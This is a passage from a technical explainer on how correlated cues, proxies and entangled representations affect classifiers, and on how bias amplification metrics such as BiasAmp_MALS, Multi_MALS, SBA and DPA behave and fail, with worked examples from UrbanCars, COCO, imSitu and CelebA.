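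The odds of 16 to 1 are correct only if the cues are independent given the label. The career break and the university might be independent in this sense, if nothing connects them except that each is correlated with success in the job. A career break and a spell of part-time work are less likely to be, because both often come from looking after a child. If the two always occurred together, the second cue would add no information, so the odds would stay at 4 to 1 and the signal would still outweigh them.

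A learner that treats copies as independent counts the same evidence twice. *Naive Bayes*, a simple classifier, does this because it assumes all features are independent given the label. It arrives at odds of 16 to 1, and since the copies always agree, they decide every case, whatever the signal is. Its accuracy is 80% on the training data, ten points below that of the signal alone, and 50% where the cues are random.

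Logistic regression does not assume that attributes are independent, so with enough data it gives two copies of an attribute the same total weight as one. But it can divide this weight between them in any proportion, so each copy may seem to have little influence. Deleting one copy and retraining does not change the predictions, because the remaining copy receives the full weight.

Real cues mostly lie somewhere between independence and copying. Let q be the probability that both are wrong. Each is wrong 20% of the time, so both are right with probability 0.6 + q, and when they agree the odds in their favour are

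$$\frac{0.6+q}{q}$$

This gives odds of 16 to 1 when the cues are independent (q = 0.04) and 4 to 1 when they are copies (q = 0.20). The odds exceed the signal's 9 to 1 only if q is below 0.075, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 between the cues' errors. A fairly mild dependence is therefore enough for the signal to prevail, if the learner accounts for it. A learner that ignores the dependence does more harm than before, because both cues are now wrong for more people. With q = 0.10, it would misclassify everyone in that 10%, and its accuracy would be 88%, again lower than the signal's.

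A classifier cannot recognize copies if the signal and all the cues match the label in every training example, because they then all look like copies of the label. Alavi analyses this case for the *max-margin* classifier, which separates the two classes with the widest possible gap and which gradient descent approaches after long training. In this classifier, a feature's contribution is proportional to the square of its size in the input, no matter how many other features repeat its information. If the signal contributes 1 and each of two cues contributes 0.8, the cues together outweigh the signal, even though the signal is the strongest of the three and would classify the training set perfectly by itself.

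### How weak proxies reveal a deleted group

*Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) points out that deleting gender, race or another sensitive attribute from the data is generally not enough to prevent discrimination, because other variables, called *proxies*, can encode group membership. Deleting the sensitive attribute is known as *fairness through unawareness*.

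Many weak proxies can together reveal an attribute, even if each one reveals little. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) give the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. Visits to one website reveal very little about a person's gender, but a browsing history contains many such weak correlations.

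Suppose that each proxy identifies a person's group with 60% accuracy, that the two groups are equally large, and that the proxies are independent given the group. A majority vote among n of them, for odd n, is right with probability

$$\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{\,n-k}$$

This is 68% for five proxies, 79% for fifteen and 93% for 51. The textbook illustrates the effect with normally distributed features whose averages differ slightly between the two groups. If the averages differ by d standard deviations, the best classifier using n such independent features has an accuracy of Φ(d√n/2), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 0.2, the accuracy is 54% for one feature, 84% for a hundred and 98% for four hundred.

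When other features together carry the information in a deleted attribute, they form a *redundant encoding* of it. According to Barocas and colleagues, a classifier that used the attribute will learn to use such an encoding after the attribute is removed, and will make essentially the same predictions. This happens only if there are enough features and group membership helped predict the label, so a model does not necessarily rely on group membership just because it can be reconstructed from the inputs.

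The difference between independent cues and copies matters here too. Suppose the group matches the label 80% of the time, and each of fifteen proxies matches the group 60% of the time and is related to the label only through the group. Each proxy then matches the label just 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). If all fifteen point to the same group, the odds for that group are about 438 to 1, and the odds for the label are almost 4 to 1, about the same as if the group itself were included in the data. Additional proxies cannot push the label's odds past 4 to 1. But a learner that treats the fifteen as independent given the label will raise 56/44 to the fifteenth power and get odds of about 37 to 1, enough to overturn an opposing signal of 9 to 1.

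A single proxy is sometimes enough to bias a prediction. In *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning*, Maughan and Near (2020) trained a small network on Adult, a standard income-prediction dataset. They measured how sensitive each prediction was to small changes in a given feature by taking the derivative of the output with respect to that feature. Of 14 features, "relationship", which records a person's role in the household (such as "husband" or "wife"), had the highest average sensitivity, ahead of education and occupation. Maughan and Near suggest that it may act as a proxy for gender, which is plausible, though they did not test it. They also warn that their measure does not account for redundant encodings, so a model can have low sensitivity to the gender feature and still make unfair predictions through features correlated with it.

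### UrbanCars

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, an image benchmark for studying two cues at once. (The title refers to repairs that reduce a model's reliance on one cue but increase its reliance on another.) Each image has a car in the centre and an object to its right, both pasted onto a background. The model has to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The two cues are the background, which is either urban (such as an alley) or rural (such as a forest road), and the object, which is also either urban (such as a fire hydrant or stop sign) or rural (such as a cow or horse).

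In the training set, the background matches the type of car in 95% of the images, and so does the object. The two are independent given the label, so both match in 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of the images. Only the background fails to match in 4.75%, only the object in another 4.75%, and both in 0.25%. *GRIT (2025)*, which uses the same benchmark, reports 3,610, 190, 190 and 10 images per label, respectively. In the validation and test sets, all the combinations are equally frequent.

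Li and colleagues first calculate the *in-distribution accuracy*, which is the average of the accuracies in the different combinations, weighted by their shares of the training set. They then compare it with the accuracy where a cue is uncommon:

- The *background gap* is the accuracy on images where only the background is uncommon, minus the in-distribution accuracy.
- The *co-occurring object gap* is the same difference for images where only the object is uncommon.
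- The *combined gap* is the difference for images where both are uncommon.

They introduced these gaps because worst-group accuracy tends to reflect only the images where both cues are uncommon, so it does not show how much a model depends on each cue separately.

After standard training, a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, had an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6%. The background gap was −15.3 points, the object gap −11.2 and the combined gap −69.2. The table converts these gaps into accuracies. The accuracy for the common combination follows from the other four numbers.

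| Background | Object | Share of training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | 90.25% | about 99.2% |
| Uncommon | Common | 4.75% | 82.3% |
| Common | Uncommon | 4.75% | 86.4% |
| Uncommon | Uncommon | 0.25% | 28.4% |

The two single drops add up to 26.5 points, but the combined drop is 2.6 times as large. An accuracy of 28.4% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model usually predicts the wrong type of car when both cues point to it.

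The worked example follows this pattern. A cue that matches the label 95% of the time gives odds of 19 to 1, and two such cues together give odds of 361 to 1. If the car's shape gives odds somewhere in between, the model will be right when one cue points to the wrong label and wrong when two do. The accuracies are not exactly 100% and 0% because some cars in real images are easier to recognize than others.

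A rough calculation suggests that the large combined drop requires no special interaction between the cues. The calculation assumes that the evidence for the correct answer varies across images along a normal curve, that the model is right when the evidence is above zero, and that each uncommon cue lowers the evidence by a fixed amount. Under these assumptions, the accuracies with no uncommon cue and with one imply that an uncommon background lowers the evidence by about 1.5 standard deviations and an uncommon object by about 1.3. Subtracting both gives a predicted accuracy of 35%, not far from the measured 28.4%. With a logistic curve, the prediction is 19%. Most images have enough evidence to stay above zero after one reduction, but two reductions push most of them below it.

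Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars and repeated the standard training. In-distribution accuracy was 98.5%. The gaps were −8.3 and −10.1 points with one cue uncommon and −61.4 points with both uncommon, so the combined drop was more than three times the sum of the single ones. The same calculation predicts an accuracy of 42% with both cues uncommon, and the measured accuracy was 37.1%. That figure is an average over the two kinds of car, and accuracy in the worst group was only 20.0%. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, averaged their results over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a different type of image network. With standard training, accuracy was 98.3% where the cues matched the label and 47.7% in the worst group. The size of the drop evidently depends on the network and the details of training, but it was large in all three studies.

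Alavi also tested more directly whether the effects of cues add up inside a network. Models learned to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 images with four added cues (a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating), each of which matched the label 95% of the time. With standard training, accuracy was 99.2% on new images with the same correlations and 0.0% on the worst combination of cues. Alavi then measured how much reversing each cue on its own changed the model's score for individual images, and added up these changes to predict the accuracy when several cues were reversed. The predictions explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy between combinations, across models that relied on all, some or none of the four cues. This is strong evidence that the effects simply add up, at least for artificial cues that are independent given the label.

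A model trained on UrbanCars starts relying on the background sooner than on the object. Li and colleagues checked the predictions on the validation set after each *epoch*, or complete pass through the training data. After the first epoch, the predictions agreed with the background in 82.6% of the images and with the object in 60.6%. After the second, both figures were about 71%. Someone who checks early in training could therefore identify the background as the main problem and underestimate the object's influence.

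Li and colleagues also found several natural cues in ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Many of its training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images reduced the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%. Standard networks also lost accuracy when the texture or the background changed. These tests changed one cue at a time, so they show that a model can depend on several natural cues but not how those cues combine.

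### When correlated factors share a representation

Attributes can also become mixed together before any label is involved. Many systems first learn a *representation*, a short list of numbers that describes each input, and later use it for various predictions. Ideally the representation is *disentangled*, meaning that each underlying factor, such as an object's size or colour, has its own number. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when two factors vary together. Its introductory example is foot length and body height. A model that sees only the usual combinations may store both as a general "size".

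Träuble and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct the image from them. These models normally assume that the numbers are independent. If one number stood for foot length and another for height, the model would generate very short people with very large feet more often than they occur in the data, which contain hardly any. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, such a model can match the distribution of correlated data perfectly only if its representation is entangled, so fitting the data well works against disentanglement.

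The study included 4,260 models. For the main part, the researchers took three sets of artificial images in which all factors normally vary independently, and selected training images so that two factors were correlated. They were most likely to choose images in which both factors were at the same point in their ranges, and the probability fell along a normal curve of width σ as the two positions moved apart. A smaller σ therefore means a stronger correlation. For each setting they trained 180 models, using six training methods, six configurations of each method and five random starts of each configuration. They then scored how hard it was to separate the two factors using the numbers in the representation, with a higher score meaning more entanglement.

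| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

Entanglement increased with the correlation in all three sets, though the effect was large only in Shapes3D. In the Shapes3D models trained on strongly correlated data, two numbers typically encoded both size and angle. One tracked how the two factors rose together, and the other tracked the smaller deviations from that pattern. Anyone who uses one of these numbers to measure size also gets information about the angle.

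Träuble and colleagues treated one of the two correlated factors as a sensitive attribute and calculated how unfair a prediction of the other would be, using a measure derived from demographic parity. Unfairness rose with the strength of the correlation. Earlier work had found that such representations can be unfair even without correlated factors, so the correlation makes an existing problem worse.

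The models could still represent unusual combinations despite entanglement. Träuble and colleagues took the least entangled of the 180 models trained on the most strongly correlated Shapes3D data and gave it images of large objects at small viewing angles, a combination absent from training. The model reconstructed the images correctly, and their positions in its representation continued the pattern of the training images. The representation still contained information about both object size and viewing angle, although no single number in it encoded only one of them.

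This made a simple repair possible. Using images with known values for the two factors, the researchers fitted a linear regression to predict those values from the two entangled numbers, then replaced the numbers with the predictions. With only 100 labelled images, the score in Shapes3D fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the next. Even with 10,000 labels, the score at the strongest correlation fell only to 0.15, about twice that of the other pairs. The linear repair also failed when the correlation was spread over more than two numbers, or when a factor had no natural order, as with colour. Replacing the regression with a small neural network helped in these cases.

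Training on pairs of images that differed in just one factor worked better. It often produced perfectly disentangled representations, even when factors were strongly correlated, and sometimes reduced the unfairness score to zero. But Träuble and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs may be impossible to obtain for sensitive attributes, since nobody can change a person's sex or race and leave everything else the same.

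## Measuring amplification over combinations of attributes

In imSitu, the collection of activity photographs used in the 2017 study, most of the people unloading something are men, and so are most of the people indoors. But most of the people unloading something indoors are women. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to what people are unloading, since men tend to appear outdoors with packages and women indoors with laundry or dishes.

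A metric that measures one attribute at a time can miss amplification in such data. Suppose 100 pictures show someone unloading something. Men appear in 50 of the 60 pictures taken outdoors and 15 of the 40 taken indoors. A model predicts a man in all 60 outdoor pictures and in only 5 of the indoor ones. This raises the men's share outdoors from 83% to 100% and the women's share indoors from 62.5% to 87.5%. But the model predicts a man in 65 pictures overall, the same number as in the data, so the bias score for unloading stays at 0.65 and the amplification for that attribute is zero.

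Most pictures offer such combinations. In COCO, 78.8% of the images have more than one annotated attribute.

### The direction of amplification

BiasAmp_MALS cannot separate errors about the object from errors about the person. In COCO, men are 70% of the people pictured with keyboards, but 83% in the 2017 model's predictions. The model might detect a man and wrongly add a keyboard, or detect a keyboard and wrongly guess that the person is a man.

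Wang and Russakovsky measured errors in predicting objects from errors in predicting gender separately. Among pictures of men, the model predicted a keyboard in 0.20%, although 0.32% contain one. Among pictures with a keyboard, it predicted a man in 78%, although the true figure is 70%. The model exaggerated the association between men and keyboards only when predicting gender, so the gender predictor is the part that needs repair.

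Their metric, *directional bias amplification*, therefore has two versions, one for the influence of the group on the predicted attribute and one for the reverse. With *g* for a group and *a* for an attribute, both have the form

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{\rightarrow}=\frac{1}{|G||A|}\sum_{g\in G}\sum_{a\in A}\big[y_{ga}\Delta_{ga}+(1-y_{ga})(-\Delta_{ga})\big]$$

$$y_{ga}=\mathbb{1}\big[P(g,a)>P(g)P(a)\big]$$

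The indicator *y* equals one if the group and the attribute occur together more often than chance would produce, given how common each is. This corrects the earlier mistake with the ovens in COCO. The change Δ depends on the direction:

$$\Delta_{ga}=\begin{cases}P(\hat a\mid g)-P(a\mid g)&\text{from group to attribute}\\P(\hat g\mid a)-P(g\mid a)&\text{from attribute to group}\end{cases}$$

A hat marks a prediction. An increase counts as amplification if group and attribute are positively linked, and a decrease counts if they are negatively linked, because it also strengthens the link. In the earlier example of the exaggerating model, the rate of predicted cooking rose from 0.60 to 0.75 for women and fell from 0.40 to 0.25 for men. Both changes count as +0.15, so their average is also +0.15.

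The directional metric also detects amplification that BiasAmp_MALS misses when there are more than two groups. In one of Wang and Russakovsky's examples, the label is positive for 40 of 50 people in the first group, 10 of 50 in the second and 20 of 30 in the third. A model predicts every label in the first group correctly, but gives everyone in the second a negative label and everyone in the third a positive one. BiasAmp_MALS is zero because only the first group makes up more than a third of the positives, and its share does not change. The directional score from group to label is 0.178.

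To test the metric on real images, they trained a network on COCO after covering the people with a partly transparent or a complete mask. With less of the person visible, gender should influence the predicted objects less, and objects should influence the predicted gender more. Amplification from group (gender) to attribute (objects) fell from 0.0009 without masks to −0.0051 with complete ones, while amplification in the other direction rose from 0.027 to 0.049. BiasAmp_MALS rose from 0.010 to 0.019, which would wrongly suggest that hiding people makes every kind of amplification worse. Over five training runs, the results for the two kinds of mask overlapped, so only the difference between masked and unmasked images is fairly clear.

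The extra detail has a price. The directional metric needs the true groups and attributes of the test pictures, while BiasAmp_MALS needs only predictions.

### The multi-attribute formulas

Zhao and colleagues extended both metrics from single attributes to sets of attributes. Three attributes *a₁*, *a₂* and *a₃* form seven such sets: three with one attribute, three pairs, and all three together. The number of possible sets roughly doubles with each new attribute, but the metric includes only those that occur at least once in both the training set and the test set.

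For a set *m*, the bias score is the share of one group among all the pictures that contain every attribute in *m*. The undirected version of the new metric starts from the change in this score:

$$\Delta_{gm}=\mathbb{1}\big[\text{bias}_{\text{train}}(m,g)>\tfrac{1}{|G|}\big]\big(\text{bias}_{\text{test}}(m,g)-\text{bias}_{\text{train}}(m,g)\big)$$

$$\text{Multi}_{\text{MALS}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{g\in G}\sum_{m\in M}|\Delta_{gm}|$$

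For each set of attributes, the metric finds the groups that are over-represented with it in the training data and measures how much their share changes in the predictions. It then averages the sizes of these changes over all the sets. Zhao and colleagues multiply the results by 100 to give percentage points. They also report the variance of the changes, to show whether a few sets account for most of the total.

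The difference from BiasAmp_MALS, apart from the combinations, is the pair of vertical bars. They turn every change into a positive number. The directional version has them too:

$$\text{Multi}_{\rightarrow}=\frac{1}{|G||M|}\sum_{g\in G}\sum_{m\in M}\big[y_{gm}|\Delta_{gm}|+(1-y_{gm})|{-\Delta_{gm}}|\big]$$

Here *y* and Δ are defined as for single attributes, with the set *m* in place of *a*.

### A test with three corner pixels

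Zhao and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to show that combinations of attributes can matter when single attributes do not. They randomly split the ten digits into two equal groups. Each image had up to three white corner pixels, which served as the attributes. A small network had to predict the group and the pixels.

Each pixel on its own was perfectly balanced, with a bias score of 0.5, but the pair *a₁* and *a₂* had a score of 0.80 for one group. That may sound impossible, so here is one way to arrange it with 100 images per group:

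| White pixels | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both *a₁* and *a₂* | 40 | 10 |
| Only *a₁* | 10 | 40 |
| Only *a₂* | 10 | 40 |
| Neither | 40 | 10 |

Pixels *a₁* and *a₂* are each white in 50 images per group, so neither pixel alone gives any information about the group. But of the 50 images in which both are white, 40 are in group 1. A model that uses the two pixels together can identify the group with 80% accuracy.

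The trained networks exaggerated almost all of these links:

| Combination | Bias score in training | Bias score in predictions |
|---|---|---|
| *a₁*, *a₂* | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| *a₁*, *a₃* | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| *a₂*, *a₃* | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| *a₁*, *a₂*, *a₃* | 0.94 | 1.00 |

All the single-attribute metrics gave 0.0, while Multi_MALS gave 9.2. The directional versions gave only 0.3 from group to attributes and 0.2 from attributes to group.

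BiasAmp_MALS is zero partly by construction, because its formula counts only attributes with scores above the balance point and so leaves out an attribute at exactly 0.5, whatever the model predicts. The zero therefore doesn't prove that the predictions for single pixels stayed balanced. But the rise from 0.80 to 0.92 or 0.99 is real amplification, and no metric restricted to single attributes could have measured it. The test shows that amplification can arise in combinations of individually balanced attributes, but not how often this happens in natural images.

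Zhao and colleagues also ran the test with blurred digits, which made the group hard to recognize. Amplification from group to attributes fell from 8.9 to 0.0, and amplification from attributes to group rose from 0.3 to 1.3. The two measures also moved in these directions in the experiment with masked people.

### Models balanced one attribute at a time

The experiments on natural images used COCO, imSitu and CelebA. In CelebA, hair colour replaced gender, which gave three groups. To be included, an attribute had to occur with each group more than 100 times for objects in COCO, more than 5 times for activities in imSitu, and more than 500 times for facial features in CelebA.

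They then repeated pictures of under-represented pairs until the bias score of each single attribute was within 0.025 of balance in COCO and imSitu, and within 0.07 in CelebA. They balanced the validation and test sets in the same way, so most of the remaining imbalance was in combinations of attributes. They trained a ResNet-50 on each balanced dataset to predict the group and all the attributes at once, and averaged the results over five runs.

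| | COCO | imSitu | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | women, men | women, men | black, blond, brown hair |
| Attributes | 52 objects | 361 activities; indoors or outdoors | 23 facial features |
| Single attributes only | 5.5 | 1.3 | 27.4 |
| Combinations of two or more | 22.3 | 18.0 | 23.2 |
| All sets together | 21.9 | 9.4 | 23.1 |

The last three rows give the undirected score with absolute values. In COCO and imSitu, combinations scored far higher than single attributes, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that combinations cause more amplification on average. The undirected score rose with the number of attributes combined in all three datasets. The score from group to attributes rose with combination size in COCO and imSitu, while the score from attributes to group stayed roughly constant.

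CelebA fits the conclusion less well, because its score for single attributes, 27.4, is higher than its score for combinations. The score of 27.4 also conflicts with the paper's ranking of single attributes, where the largest change was 6.5 points, for a receding hairline. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so one of the two numbers must be wrong. The last two rows for CelebA are nearly equal, but this does not show which number is wrong, because adding 23 single attributes to a very large number of combinations hardly changes the average.

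### The size of the person in the picture

In the balanced models, amplification from group to attributes was very small, at 0.3 for COCO, 0.1 for imSitu and 0.6 for CelebA. Amplification from attributes to group was 22.2, 13.0 and 5.5, respectively. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the people in COCO and imSitu are often not the main subject, so a network has trouble recognizing their gender and cannot use it much to predict objects. CelebA, by contrast, consists of portraits.

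They checked this by sorting COCO pictures by the size of the box around the person. Amplification from group to attributes increased with box size, with a correlation of 0.89 for single attributes and 0.94 for all sets. This agrees with Hall and colleagues' finding that networks amplify less when the group is hard to see.

However, part of the gap between the two directions comes from their different scales. The group-to-attributes score measures changes in how often a combination occurs among, say, pictures of women. If 0.1% of those pictures contain a bus and a banana, the rate can fall by at most 0.1 points. The attributes-to-group score measures changes in the share of women among the few pictures with a bus and a banana, which can change by up to 100 points. So a score of 0.3 from group to attributes and 22.2 from attributes to group does not mean that objects influence the predicted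 gender about 70 times as much as gender influences the predicted objects.

### Increases and decreases in one number

Multi_MALS uses absolute values, so it rises whether a model strengthens or weakens a bias. Zhao and colleagues report the same averages with their signs, which lets readers separate the two effects. If *I* is the contribution of all increases and *D* that of all decreases, the absolute score is *I* + *D* and the signed score is *I* − *D*.

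| | Signed score | Absolute score | Increases | Decreases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, single attributes | −1.9 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| COCO, all sets | −16.3 | 21.9 | 2.8 | 19.1 |
| imSitu, single attributes | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| imSitu, all sets | −2.4 | 9.4 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| CelebA, all sets | −8.4 | 23.1 | 7.4 | 15.8 |

In COCO, decreases in bias make up 87% of the score of 21.9. Predictions for combinations were on average much less biased than the training data, so calling this score "amplification" is misleading. The increases alone were still larger for all sets than for single attributes (2.8 versus 1.8 in COCO, and 3.5 versus 0.8 in imSitu). The claim that combinations amplify more therefore holds only in a much weaker form, at least before accounting for chance.

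The paper's top-ranked combinations show the problem most clearly. For COCO, they include a bus with a banana, and a dog with a pizza and a couch, each with a change of 100 points. For imSitu, they include crying indoors, with 86.7 points, and drumming indoors, with 85.7. With two groups, the formula includes only a group whose training share is above 50%, so no increase can reach 50 points, and changes this large must be reversals. For the bus with a banana, all the training pictures showed one gender and all the predictions gave the other. The model made mistakes there, but it did not exaggerate the training correlation.

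In the directional formula, the absolute values have a further consequence. Since |−Δ| equals |Δ|,

$$y_{gm}|\Delta_{gm}|+(1-y_{gm})|{-\Delta_{gm}}|=|\Delta_{gm}|$$

and the indicator *y* disappears. It was there to distinguish changes that strengthen a link from changes that weaken it. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, point this out and give an example from COMPAS, the dataset on reoffending. They trained a decision tree to predict race and reoffending from age and criminal history. Wang and Russakovsky's metric gave −0.078 for the influence of reoffending on predicted race, because the predictions weakened the link. The multi-attribute version gave +0.078.

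Zhao and colleagues chose absolute values partly to avoid the cancellation described earlier. It also occurred in another test with corner pixels, where BiasAmp_MALS was about zero for one model although the score for one pixel had risen by 61 points and the score for another had fallen by 60. Wang and Russakovsky had suggested reporting each pair of group and attribute separately, but Zhao and colleagues object that long lists make it hard to compare models. They also argue that absolute values have a clear ideal of zero, whereas with signed scores it is not obvious whether −10 is better than 0.

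Their last reason is that a decrease can also do harm. In imSitu, women are 52% of the people typing, and a model that predicts fewer of them makes women less visible in that activity. An increase for baking, where women are 60%, would strengthen a stereotype. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that absolute values don't distinguish increases from decreases, and that which is preferable depends on the case. They recommend reporting signed and absolute scores together.

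These are good reasons to measure how far predictions depart from the data in either direction, but not to call every departure amplification. Reporting increases and decreases separately would keep them from cancelling out and preserve their direction, and each number would have an ideal value of zero.

### How much chance could explain

Rare combinations cause a different problem. If a combination occurs in only a few pictures, its gender ratio will differ by chance between the training and test sets, even if the model makes no mistakes.

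*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) analyses metrics that compare a model's accuracy or error rate across many groups. It proves that an average of absolute differences is too high on average when each value comes from a limited sample, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel once they lose their signs (a case of Jensen's inequality). The excess is largest when some groups are small. In the Adult dataset, many combinations of race and ten-year age bracket contain only one person.

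The same argument applies to combinations of objects. Suppose that a combination occurs in *n* training pictures and *n* test pictures, that the person in each is equally likely to be a man or a woman, and that the model predicts everything correctly. For odd *n*, its expected contribution to Multi_MALS is

$$\binom{2n}{n}\Big/4^{n}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi n}}$$

The signed change will be negative on average. The formula selects the gender that happens to be over-represented in the training pictures, and in new pictures its share tends to fall back towards one half. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an extreme value to be followed by a more ordinary one. A perfect model would get these scores:

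| Pictures of the combination in each set | Expected absolute score | Expected signed score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | −19 |
| 7 | 21 | −16 |
| 25 | 11 | −8 |
| 101 | 6 | −4 |

The measured scores for COCO were 21.9 and −16.3. A perfect model would produce nearly the same scores if every combination appeared in about seven pictures per set. The match is slightly less close when we account for the real training set being about 1.7 times as large as the test set. With nine training pictures and five test pictures for each combination, the expected scores are 22.5 and −13.7.

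This calculation suggests that chance could account for most of the COCO score. Chance could also explain why the score rises with the size of a combination, since larger combinations are rarer. But the calculation does not prove that the result is noise. Combinations vary in frequency, and many are truly linked to one gender, which would make increases and decreases more nearly equal. The network also made many mistakes, and random mistakes weaken correlations. With six objects in a combination, the network has many chances to make a mistake.

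The small margins of error that Zhao and colleagues report, such as ±0.2 for COCO, do not rule this out. They come from five training runs on the same data, so every run has the same accidental gender ratios. The balancing adds to the problem by repeating pictures in the test set. Ten copies of one picture count as ten pictures in the formula but contain no more information than one.

*Bootstrapping*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test data, does not fully solve the problem either. Lum and colleagues show that it adds sampling noise and produces intervals around a value that is already too high. They propose an estimate of the variance between groups that subtracts both sources of noise. On the Adult data, uncorrected metrics indicated significant disparities, but the corrected one did not. Nobody seems to have applied such a correction to Multi_MALS.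 A simpler check would be to calculate Multi_MALS from the true test labels instead of the predictions. This would give the score of a perfect model, and only the excess over that score could be due to the model being tested.

Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, object to including rare combinations for the same reason. They tested a version of Multi_MALS that omits them, using COCO with two broad categories of objects, sports or outdoor objects and kitchen or indoor ones. With rare combinations included, a model with standard training scored 8.55 and a model they had trained to ignore the objects scored 7.88, so the two looked almost equally biased. With rare combinations left out, the scores were 8.53 and 0.73.

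### When the test data have a different distribution

Dwivedi and colleagues' main criticism is that Multi_MALS, like BiasAmp_MALS, does not separate the bias a model adds from any difference between the training and test data.

The example uses handwritten digits in which both the digit and the background are coloured. In the training set, each colour matches a particular digit at a rate *q*, the bias ratio. The test set does not have these correlations. At a bias ratio of 0.99, Multi_MALS was 14.54 for the model with standard training and 26.66 for the debiased model. The debiased model was almost twice as bad by this measure, but it identified 74.6% of the test digits correctly, compared with 25.5% for the standard model.

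As an idealized example, suppose 99% of the training images with a certain colour show the digit 3, but in the test set that colour is equally common with all ten digits. A perfect model will predict a 3 for 10% of the test images with that colour. The score for this pair falls by 89 points, and taking the absolute value counts this drop as amplification. A model that keeps relying on the colour scores better because its predictions stay closer to the training data.

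The ranking isn't always wrong. At a bias ratio of 0.95, the debiased model had the lower score, 12.38 against 14.41, but at 0.90 its score was again higher. The criticism applies only to the use of Multi_MALS on a held-out distribution, but researchers usually test debiased models on one.

Dwivedi and colleagues propose a replacement, *Scaled Bias Amplification* (SBA), which uses only the test set. Let $C^{\text{pred}}_{gm}$ be the number of test images with the attributes *m* that the model assigns to group *g*, and $C^{\text{act}}_{gm}$ the true number. Then

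$$\text{SBA}=\frac{1}{|G||M|}\sum_{g\in G}\sum_{m\in M}\omega_{gm}\left|\frac{C^{\text{pred}}_{gm}}{\sum_{g'}C^{\text{pred}}_{g'm}}-\frac{C^{\text{act}}_{gm}}{\sum_{g'}C^{\text{act}}_{g'm}}\right|$$

$$\omega_{gm}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{g'}C^{\text{act}}_{g'm}+\epsilon}}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Each term compares a group's predicted share with its true share in the same images, so a perfect model always scores zero. Using the same images for both shares removes the effects of the changed distribution and of accidental differences between the training and test sets. On the coloured digits, the standard model's score rose with the bias ratio from 0.26 to 0.61 and 1.07, while the debiased model scored 0.05, 0.10 and 0.32. The two models therefore rank in the same order by SBA as by accuracy.

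The first problem with SBA is that its weight ω favours noisy estimates for rare combinations, although the paper says it keeps them from dominating the score. A combination with 4 test images has a weight of about 0.5, and one with 400 has a weight of 0.05. If the predicted share is wrong by 25 points in both, the rare combination adds ten times as much to the score, even though a single wrong prediction can cause its error.

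The weight also makes the score depend on the size of the test set. If every test image appeared four times, all the shares would stay the same, but the weights and the score would halve. Scores from different datasets are therefore not comparable.

SBA also keeps the absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a model strengthens or weakens a link. This may explain a strange result on CelebA, where the label was gender and the auxiliary factors were lipstick and heavy make-up. BAdd, an existing debiasing method, had an SBA of 1.39, against 0.37 for standard training. Yet BAdd was more accurate on the faces where the cue points to the wrong gender (93.0% against 89.1% for lipstick, and 91.0% against 84.7% for make-up). BAdd may have overcorrected, making the predicted link weaker than the true one.

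SBA combines the bias a model reproduces from its training data with the bias it adds, so it does not strictly measure bias amplification in the sense of the 2017 paper. If a model transfers a training correlation unchanged to test data that lack it, SBA counts the whole correlation, although the model has added nothing to what it learned. This can be the more useful quantity after a correlation shift.

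### Other metrics since 2024

Tokas and colleagues designed their own metric, *Directional Predictability Amplification* (DPA), to keep both the direction and the sign. It replaces counting with prediction. To measure the influence of the group on a label, they train a small auxiliary model to predict the true label from the group, and another to predict the main model's output from the group. If Ψ_D and Ψ_M are the success rates of these two models, then

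$$\text{DPA}=\frac{\Psi_M-\Psi_D}{\Psi_M+\Psi_D}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means the predictions depend on the group more than the true labels do. Before the comparison, the researchers randomly change true labels until they contain as many errors as the predictions, so that ordinary mistakes don't look like a reduction in bias. The idea comes from leakage, an earlier, non-directional metric that *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) still uses.

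DPA can register a change even when every annotated attribute is balanced. In a version of COCO with 12 balanced objects, DPA rose from 0.023 to 0.104 as the researchers covered more of each person and the network relied more on the background to predict gender. BiasAmp_MALS and Wang and Russakovsky's metric stayed at zero.

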